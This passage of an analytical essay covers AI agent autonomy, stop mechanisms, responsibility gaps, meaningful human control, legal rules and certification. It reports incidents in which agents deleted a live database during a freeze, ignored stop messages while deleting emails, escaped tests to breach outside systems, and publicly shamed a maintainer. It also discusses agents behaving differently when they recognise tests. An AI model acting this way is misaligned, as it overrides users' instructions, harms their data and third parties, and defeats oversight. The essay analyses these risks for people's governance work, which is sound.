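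The paper concludes that reducing a system's autonomy changes how it fails rather than whether it fails. But it covers only failures, so it can't show whether agents with less autonomy fail less often. It also argues that what a person can see, stop and undo depends more on how the agent is set up than on the underlying model. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare one model across several set-ups. Its high-autonomy group also combines people who approved a plan in advance with people who saw only a summary afterwards, so it can't show how much advance approval helps.

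### Two agents that their users couldn't stop

In July 2025 a company founder using a coding agent from the software company Replit declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to make any changes. The agent deleted his company's live database anyway, and he found out only afterward. By its own account, the agent had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

The founder's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the database if it did not comply. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. If the founder had withdrawn the agent's access to the live database, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent decided.

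Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, saw her OpenClaw agent begin to delete her Gmail inbox in bulk and told it several times to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. She had to get to her computer and shut down the program, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She had noticed the problem and knew what to do, but the only stop that worked was out of her reach.

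### What makes a stop usable

Yue sent her messages through the channel she used to give the agent work, so they could succeed only if the agent acted on them. Shutting down the program did not depend on the agent. An operator can also cancel the agent's passwords and access tokens or cut its network connection without relying on the agent. The off-switch game concerns when a system has a reason to let a person stop it, but a **separate channel** for stopping it works even if it has none. The channel has to be within reach, which for many people means on their phone, and has to stop any other programs the agent has started.

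Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control usually did so from outside, with a second device, an administrator or, in the case of the speaker, the police. They also found few controls between letting an agent carry on and switching it off. A user who can stop an agent only by losing a whole night's work may hesitate to act on a small worry. A pause button, or a way to withdraw one permission while the rest of the work continues, would make it easier to act early.

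The system also needs a **safe state** to stop in. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, where they were in the way. When Waymo suspended its service that day, it told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in stages.

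Software can also stop at a bad point. If an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system and its user halts it after 4,000, each system holds only part of the data. Database engineers avoid this with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent that works in transactions can stop at any point without leaving a change half-finished. Work outside the database is harder to undo. An Australian telecoms company's software kept sending technicians to faults by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping the software would not have called back the technicians already on the road.

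**Reversible actions** give overseers more time to correct mistakes they miss at first. An agent can move emails to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, or hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. As the nine-second case shows, backups help only if the agent can't delete them too.

Approval is also more practical if users review only irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. If that held for the 1,000 actions in the earlier example, eight would be irreversible. A user could spend ten minutes on each and finish in an hour and 20 minutes, instead of giving 30 seconds to every request for a whole day. However, Claude classified the calls itself and the sample covers many kinds of work, so the share in a particular job could be much higher. This approach also requires someone to identify the irreversible actions correctly.

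Disclosing information belongs on that list because it cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues describe a financial company's agent that exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded like routine administration. The agent did not need approval for the export, and the log recorded it only after the data had left.

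## Who answers for a system's independent decisions

No stop button could bring back the 45,000 customer records that the financial company's agent exported, but the customers could still ask who would explain what happened, who would compensate them and who should have prevented it. An autonomous system is **governable** if:

- people can set limits on what it does, and enforce them without relying on its cooperation;
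- investigators can trace each decision to the information the system had and the permission it was using;
- some person or body answers for the decision.

A system can meet one of these conditions without the others. The company could trace the export, for example, but had set no limit that would have stopped it. Tracing fails if an agent works under an employee's login, because the log then attributes the export to her. Ibrahim and Li therefore want every agent to have its own identity, act only under authority a user has delegated, and leave a record auditors can check.

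"Answering" for a decision can mean several things. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) illustrates three of them with a human-resources executive who rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity. He is *answerable* if he can explain the decision, and *accountable* if it is fair to blame or punish him. The decision is *attributable* to him if it reflects his own values. There is also legal *liability*, the duty to pay. These can fall on different people. An engineer may be able to explain a system's decision, and the company may have to pay for it, even if nobody deserves blame.

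### The responsibility-gap argument

When an ordinary machine causes harm, people usually blame whoever had control of it. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, they hold him responsible, since everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), uses this example to argue that a manual transfers control of a machine to its operator by telling her what the machine will do.

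No manual can fully describe how a machine will behave if it keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay isn't a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

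Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a much worse case. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Together, Matthias and Sparrow support this argument:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she could control or foresee it.
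2. Nobody can control or foresee some of the decisions of an autonomous system.
3. So no person is to blame for those decisions.
4. The system is not to blame either.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame for them.

Sparrow defends the argument by ruling out each party that might be held responsible. The programmers may have warned customers that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and blaming the programmers for what it later learned to do would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer gave the order to deploy the aircraft but did not choose the target. Blaming the aircraft makes sense only if somebody could punish it, and Sparrow thinks it can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy.

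Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are not mature enough to bear the blame. He believes a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, and that morality and law will have to find another way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

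### Whether the premises hold

*Foreseeing* an outcome can mean predicting the particular event or knowing that events of that kind are likely. Someone who throws lit cigarettes into dry grass can't predict which field will burn, but we blame him for the fire. Matthias does not accept statistical knowledge as sufficient. Even if 97 per cent of learning lifts run close to their best performance, he writes, this guarantees nothing about any one lift. That standard seems too strict, because negligent people rarely know more than that harm is likely. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without adequate warning of the dangers.

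*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives three conditions for responsibility: the agent had control over her action, the action caused the outcome, and she believed she could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. None of these requires her to have predicted the system's exact decision. An administrator who gives a system unlimited access to customer records controls that choice and can avoid blame for a leak by restricting access.

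Read this way, premise 2 covers far fewer cases. Someone could have foreseen that an agent that could delete a live database might do so, and that a robotaxi might lose track of a pedestrian it had just hit. The argument still applies when everybody took reasonable care and the system did something harmful that nobody had reason to expect. Such cases probably exist, and they may become more common as systems do more unfamiliar work.

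### Blaming the decision to deploy

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies to Sparrow that the commander could have chosen not to activate the weapon, so she had control and can be to blame for what it did.

Sparrow had anticipated this reply, and he accepts it for weapons that are merely unpredictable. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that a shell may land in the wrong place, and she is responsible if it does. But an autonomous weapon selects its own targets for its own reasons. Sparrow argues that the more the weapon really makes the choice, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for the result.

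This answer depends on a strong notion of autonomy. Sparrow has in mind machines with something like their own desires and values, such as an aircraft that wants revenge for its fallen comrades, and he says that the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to artillery. A robotaxi or a research agent can be fully autonomous in the sense of working without a user and still be nothing like that aircraft, so the comparison with artillery fits such systems fairly well.

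Whoever decides to deploy a system is responsible for taking that risk, but not for everything that follows. Suppose a hospital tests a scheduling agent thoroughly, finds that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff do, and deploys it. A year later, the agent cancels an urgent appointment for a reason nobody could have expected. The managers should explain why they chose the agent and what they tested. If their answers are good, it would be unfair to blame them as though they had cancelled the appointment themselves.

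The reply also works only if an identifiable person made the decision. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Most organisations have a looser hierarchy, and some agents may have nobody above them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep running after its owner dies, or that its owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies.

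Sometimes there are too many candidates for responsibility. In 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Kozlovski notes that people asked whether to blame the designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed the car on the road, or Uber itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The test driver, who was nearest the accident but had no part in designing the car, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

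### Paying without blame

Injured people can be compensated even if no one has settled who is to blame. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Under **strict liability**, a person or company pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless.

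Liability can also make systems safer. Suppose a company's agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a £2 million loss, and a safeguard costing £50,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 per cent. If the company must pay for any loss, the safeguard saves it an average of £80,000 a year, so the company has a reason to buy the safeguard whether or not anyone would blame it for the loss. But if the company is a shell with only £100,000 to lose, the safeguard saves it an average of only £4,000 a year, and it will probably not buy it. A law that relies on liability therefore also needs compulsory insurance, or some other assurance that the operator can pay.

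Compensation does not replace other forms of accountability. Sparrow thinks the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Criminal punishment is also harder to justify than compensation when no one is at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

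The responsibility gap is therefore a real gap in blame, though a smaller one than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. Victims can still receive compensation and an explanation if somebody has taken on the duty to provide them before anything goes wrong, which rarely happens without planning. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, contrasts an agent's approval with that of a colleague, whom an employer can question and discipline. If one agent approves another's work, nobody becomes responsible for it unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be.

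### Meaningful human control

Making someone responsible in advance is unfair if she has no influence over the system. **Meaningful human control** is a standard for deciding whether people have enough influence to be responsible. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners used it widely without agreeing on its meaning. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, requiring only that an operator be in the chain of decisions is too loose, because she may have time to check very little.

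Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of control over a machine includes two necessary conditions. They adapted these from work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on when people are responsible for their own actions. Fischer and Ravizza argued that to be responsible, a person must act through a process that responds to reasons, and that this process must be her own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second.

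**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change to match. One example of a tracking failure is an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It gave the right answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

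**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. A person can be responsible for harm because of a decision she made well before it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but we trace the crash to his earlier decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

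The same person must understand both the system's capabilities and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group has only one kind of understanding, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody satisfies the condition.

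Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can control a system at a distance and through technology, as long as it tracks the right reasons and the right people understand it. They disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who insist that an operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* likewise says that control depends less on a causal connection than on how well the system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons.

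### Control over a robotaxi and a research agent

A robotaxi should respond to traffic law, some unwritten customs of the road, and its passenger's choice of destination. It should not respond to a passenger's wish to run a stop sign because other drivers do. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco failed the tracking condition because it pulled over without responding to the most important fact, which was that a person was underneath it.

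An operator can also improve tracking by changing where or when the car drives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control in a lane that cyclists can't enter. Keeping robotaxis off the road while school buses are running would work the same way.

The passenger knows nothing about the software and so cannot satisfy the tracing condition. Remote staff can't easily satisfy it either if they only answer isolated questions about what a camera shows. The operating company needs someone, such as a safety director, who knows how the car behaves after a collision, knows that she will have to answer for it, and has the authority to take the cars off the road. She can satisfy the condition without approving the car's individual maneuvers.

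The level-5 agent that investigates the economic effects of generative AI should respond to its user's reasons for wanting the report. If she wants to know what happened, the agent should reject a dataset with serious errors, even if it is convenient. An evaluator could test this by planting errors in a copy of the data. If the agent uses the faulty copy as readily as the good one, it is choosing data for some other reason.

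Tracing requires the user to know what the agent does well and badly, how it might mislead her, and what will happen if people rely on the report, but she doesn't have to follow every calculation. If she then publishes the report under her own name, she is clearly answerable for it. But the case for using a level-5 agent is strongest when the material is too complex for its user to understand, and then she may be unable to judge how far to trust the agent. The developer may understand the agent's general weaknesses but know nothing about this report or its readers. Understanding would then be divided between user and developer, as it was between the programmers and commanders.

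Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them, because they think both depend on the setting. Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons may not favour a single option. If one dataset is more recent and another more complete, an informed economist could reasonably choose either. It is then unclear what the agent would have to do to track her reasons, or how she could justify its choice over the alternative.

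A system under meaningful human control may still do terrible things. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to carry out an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions for such control. This shows that she is responsible for the attack but does not justify it.

### Three legal answers

Existing rules differ in whom they make responsible and what those people must do.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, guard against their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation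 using the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally verify a match before the deployer acts on it. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

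Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes some level-5 agents hard to defend, though it doesn't ban them. A level-5 agent's logs and off-switch help people monitor and stop it, but if it rejects job applicants and sends the letters itself, nobody can override a rejection before it takes effect. The provider might reply that staff can reverse the decision later, and that the Act requires only appropriate and proportionate measures. Many agents fall outside the article, including most that write research reports. Robotaxis are also largely outside it because the EU regulates vehicles under separate laws.

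Under the UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. Each authorised vehicle must have an **authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet this test. If no one on board is in charge of the vehicle, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

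A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request. Companies commit an offence if they give regulators false safety information or withhold it, as Cruise did in the United States when it left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its written report. Under an earlier act from 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

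The British scheme assigns responsibility most clearly, and is a practical answer to the gap for cars. It does not use the SAE levels, but each authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances a vehicle may drive itself, so a level-5 car would need a very broad one. A company would still answer for the car. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The act does not apply to AI agents that don't drive.

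The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, including those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Developers must design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces use it.

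The directive therefore permits weapons whose individual attacks nobody supervises. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end them or request further input. With these limits, the weapon resembles artillery, a comparison that Sparrow accepted for simpler weapons. The directive's weakness is the word "appropriate", which leaves the officials who approve a weapon to decide how much judgement is enough.

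| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Where it leaves level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Make oversight possible; assign capable people to it | Possible, but hard to justify where nobody can override a decision in time |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Self-driving entity and licensed operator | Keep the vehicle safe and legal; deal with problems on a journey | Possible for cars, with a company answering for them |
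| US Directive 3000.09 | Developers, senior officials, commanders and operators | Allow for human judgement; review, test and use weapons with care | Possible for weapons, after review unless exempt |

None of the three generally requires approval of every action. A company that runs a level-5 office agent may fall outside all of them. It still has ordinary duties under contract, data protection and other laws, but it must decide for itself how much autonomy to allow and who will answer for the result. Two recent proposals would make those decisions more systematic.

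### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue an **autonomy certificate** stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. This body could be a government, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an **autonomy case**, a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run private tests before issuing the certificate, and other developers and agents could read it in the agent's metadata.

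The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could edit a database, the agent might face new situations that require approval, so the developer would need to renew the certificate. Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker review for minor changes. Requiring renewal is sensible but demanding, since a developer may change an agent's prompts or model many times a year.

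It is hard to prove that an agent will never exceed its level. Suppose a level-4 agent has to ask before each consequential action, and it does so in 300 independent tests. An agent that skipped the request 1 per cent of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in 20. In real use, that agent would act without asking about 100 times in every 10,000 such actions, which could be a year's work. The tests would also have to resemble the real work, and an agent that recognised them as tests might be more careful than usual.

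For some claims, having software enforce them would be better evidence than testing the model. If separate software holds every payment until a person approves it, an inspector can check that software instead of predicting what the model will do. The certifying body would also need records of real use that the agent cannot alter, to see whether the approval step still works after an update. Dykstra proposes measuring how well the claims about a system remain linked to evidence and how quickly an organisation withdraws a claim that a change has made invalid, both of which would be useful tests of a certificate.

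Even a reliable certificate would show only how much the user is involved, not that the agent is safe or that the user is a person. It also would not settle who pays when a certified agent causes harm.

### Allowed Autonomy Levels

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, engineers at ExxonMobil, propose rating what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what an organisation allows it to do from A1 to A5. The capability rating sets the upper limit for the permission rating. Reviewers start at that limit and move down until they find the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

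| Allowed level | What people do | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Start each task themselves | Carry out a single task when called |
| A2, "instructions on" | Make the decisions and take the actions | Give advice |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise | Act, with approval, reversibility or other safeguards |
| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits, handle exceptions | Carry out whole workflows, including irreversible steps |
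| A5, "mind off" | Set policies | Decide and act within those policies |

The numbers do not match those of Feng and colleagues. Nobody approves individual actions at A4, so in that respect an A4 agent is closer to their level 5 than their level 4. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

Their main rule is that a system should never operate at a higher level of autonomy than its organisation is prepared to answer for. At A4, they expect failures to come mostly from badly chosen goals and limits, so the people who set those goals and limits bear more responsibility. At A5, the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable. This establishes who is responsible, as long as the organisation actually accepts the consequences and names the people who made the decision.

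They describe two systems in use at the company. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate its capability at C4 but allow it only A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. Its capability is C3, but they allow it only A2, so it may advise but not act, because a mistake such as installing equipment of the wrong size in a well is hard to undo.

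The examples show that an organisation can give a system less autonomy than it is capable of, but they don't show that the chosen levels were right. Zheng and colleagues give no accident rates or comparison with other levels, and they leave for future work how consistently reviewers assign levels. Their reasons for the data system's level also conflict. They call its repairs reversible, but warn that a bad job could lower data quality without anyone noticing, in which case a supervisor wouldn't know to reverse it.

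As a check, two teams of reviewers could independently assign levels to the same 50 systems, using the same descriptions. If they often disagreed, the level would depend on the reviewers as much as on the system. An outside auditor could then search each system's records for actions it took without the supervision its permitted level requires. Without such checks, the company that benefits from an agent is also the only judge of how much freedom it should have.

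### What the banks changed

Banks have begun to apply several of these ideas to their own agents. According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (23 November 2026), several large and mid-sized American banks set up teams to look for weaknesses after OpenAI models escaped from a test in July and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. No bank had suffered such an incident.

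The banks are limiting which systems an agent can reach, what credentials it has, how long it can run and how much work it can do. They keep test environments separate from daily operations. They are also moving passwords, activity records and security controls out of the agents' reach, so that an agent can't change the evidence of what it did. Some are studying how to detect when an agent has started using an employee's credentials, because its actions could then be mistaken for the employee's.

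Banks are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it has started, which might otherwise keep running. They are also testing backup arrangements for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Staff will be more willing to stop an agent if the bank can keep working without it.

Most of these details come from unnamed sources, and several, including the backup tests, come from only one. Reuters does not name the banks that have taken each step or give any results, so it is too early to tell how well the measures work. They are strongest on setting limits and tracing decisions. On accountability, one source said banks need to record whether a person approved each action. Investigators can use such a record to identify the person, but it doesn't show that she understood what she was approving or had time to refuse.

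## Whether full autonomy should be granted

The banks that are tightening their controls still want to use agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that developers should not build the most autonomous ones at all:

1. The more control people cede to an AI agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. A semi-autonomous agent, over which people keep some control, offers a better balance of benefit and risk.
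3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would make up for the extra risk.
4. Therefore nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Such an agent is at the top of a five-level scale based on what the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it picks a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step to take next and when to stop.

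Full autonomy, as Mitchell and colleagues define it, differs from level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, which depends on what the user can do. An agent that matches invoices all night with two fixed tools and no supervision would be level 5 but well short of full autonomy. The argument against full autonomy is strongest for agents that meet both definitions, because they can invent new methods and nobody can redirect them.

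### Whether risk rises as people cede control

To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They used these to identify 14 values that agents might serve or damage, then judged how increasing autonomy affects each. They see only growing risks for nine of the values, including privacy, safety, security and truthfulness. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they expect both risks and benefits to grow.

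The best reason given for singling out the top level is security. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code can cause a security breach that its developers did not foresee.

The analysis relies on reasoned judgements, without measurements, and does not weigh the 14 values against one another. Some of the judgements are thinly supported. For example, Mitchell and colleagues mark the risk from humanlike behaviour as growing with autonomy, but explain only that it is present at every level.

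They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error. The incident is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a much weaker reason to supervise an agent whose mistakes somebody can correct a week later.

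*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, provides evidence from everyday use. It searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation.

1. The search found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.
2. A cheap language model discarded 94.6 per cent of them, leaving 183,420.
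3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored these out of 9 for evidence of misbehaviour, and 895 scored at least 5.
4. The researchers merged reports of the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

In each incident, an AI system appeared to act against people's intentions, conceal something, or both. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI doesn't seem to explain the increase.

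No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and published a blog post shaming the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected it. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not been written to provoke such behaviour. About three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility.

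The count also isn't adjusted for the number of agents in use. If five times as many agents were at work in March as in October, and each misbehaved as often as before, wider use could explain the whole increase. The comparison with other posts doesn't rule this out, because people can use agents more without complaining about AI more.

The researchers used a language model to screen out fake screenshots and ordinary errors. In a check on 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the human reviewers' consensus about as well as the two reviewers agreed with each other. This suggests that the model interprets posts reasonably well, but not that the posts are true. The count also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and posted about. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases, and that the Centre thinks its figures are probably too low.

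Press reports give the Centre's later figures. Hindustan Times reported 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. ITWeb reported that the overall rise has levelled off, which is consistent with the new peak being only 8 per cent above the old one. But higher-severity incidents rose from 1.9 to 14.1 per 30 days, and the share scoring 7 or more rose from 1.9 to 6.1 per cent.

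Wider use alone wouldn't explain that change in share, since it should produce more mild incidents as well as more severe ones. However, 14 incidents a month is a small number, and people may have stopped bothering to post about mild ones.

These counts don't separate closely supervised systems from unsupervised ones. The overreach rates from AuthorizationBench don't either, because all its agents had the same freedom to act or ask. The evidence shows that agents in ordinary use sometimes act against their users' wishes. They plausibly do more harm as people give them more control, but nobody has measured how much more.

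### Russell's question about power

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has a broader concern than any single level of autonomy. According to Hindustan Times, he asked at a summit in November 2026 how people can "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". He said that significant losses of control were already happening in cyberspace and could easily occur in financial markets. His main example was from July 2026, when OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper.

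A United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Many of the Centre's incidents are probably milder than that. For example, a user may still be able to switch off an agent that has deleted messages without permission.

Russell's question also applies below level 5. Feng and colleagues ask how to detect a level-4 agent that exploits its user's inattention and gradually persuades her to approve risky actions. If an agent were far more capable than its user, requiring her approval might achieve very little. But a level-5 agent that only sorts holiday photographs has almost no power, and Russell's question is no reason to forbid it.

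Russell's concern depends on a forecast about future systems that experts can't test in advance. He cited Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who has written that the industry is not clearly on track to solve the control problem. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Before allowing more autonomy, someone who accepts anything close to that figure will want far stronger evidence than someone who thinks the worst likely outcome is a deleted database.

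### Whether less autonomy is just as useful

Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" of full autonomy, but their own analysis makes this hard to accept. They write that systems at each higher level can assist users in more ways because they need less guidance. They also expect accurate systems to make people more efficient as autonomy increases. They may mean that the harms outweigh these benefits, but they don't estimate the size of either.

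Mitchell and colleagues consider some arguments for full autonomy. Some researchers think that fully autonomous systems would help explain human intelligence or make up for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should always keep some control, even over such a system. This reply repeats their conclusion and won't persuade anyone who doubts it.

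How much usefulness a semi-autonomous agent loses by waiting for human approval depends on its job. An agent that drafts a contract loses almost nothing if a lawyer was going to read the draft anyway, but a Mars rover that needed permission for every movement would make little progress.

The second premise also holds only if the control people keep is effective. In Anthropic's experiment on approvals, professional testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. An approval step like that adds delay and removes only a little of the risk. This weakens the case for semi-autonomous agents as people actually use them, though a developer could improve the approval step instead of removing it.

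### Two conditions for level 5

Feng and colleagues share much of this caution. They warn that simple errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better. Feng and colleagues still name two conditions that might justify building a level-5 agent.

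One reason to grant a system full autonomy is that its developer can demonstrate that human intervention makes the result worse. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 950 right. A clerk who can override it corrects 20 of its 50 mistakes but reverses 40 of its correct decisions. Together they get 930 right, 20 fewer than the agent alone.

But if one of the 20 mistakes she corrected was a refusal to pay for urgent surgery, the insurer may still want her to review claims. Someone has to decide how much each kind of error matters before judging which result is worse. The agent also has to do better than the best practical form of supervision, not just a bad one. A clerk who reviewed only the 50 largest claims might improve the result, much as a cap did better than either a fixed order or full discretion in the delegation model.

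The second condition, a closed environment such as a simulation, is easy to accept in principle but hard to verify. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models mistakenly had internet access during cybersecurity tests. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.

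A developer who relies on this condition therefore needs evidence about the environment as well as the agent, such as an independent inspection of every network connection before the run. The protection also ends when somebody takes the agent's work out of the environment and uses it. That is a natural point for a person to check the work, and checking it then doesn't slow the agent down.

### What the robotaxi record shows

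Driverless taxis are the best evidence that a system can make dangerous decisions well without a person supervising each one. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving with no one behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. A team at Waymo wrote the paper, which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

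The largest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer of these collisions with a reported injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment (76 to 98 per cent). Injury crashes were 92 per cent less frequent for pedestrians, and 82 per cent less frequent for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death were 85 per cent less frequent, but these are rare, so that estimate is much less precise. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than for human drivers.

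These results depend on the benchmark. The team matched it to the kinds of vehicle, road and location in which Waymo operated, which is much fairer than using a national average, but it still includes drunk and tired drivers. Suppose average drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, careful sober drivers have 2.5, and the robotaxi has one. The robotaxi then has 75 per cent fewer injury crashes per million miles than the first group and 60 per cent fewer than the second. The first comparison is the right one for deciding whether to replace ordinary traffic, but deciding whether to replace a professional driver requires something closer to the second.

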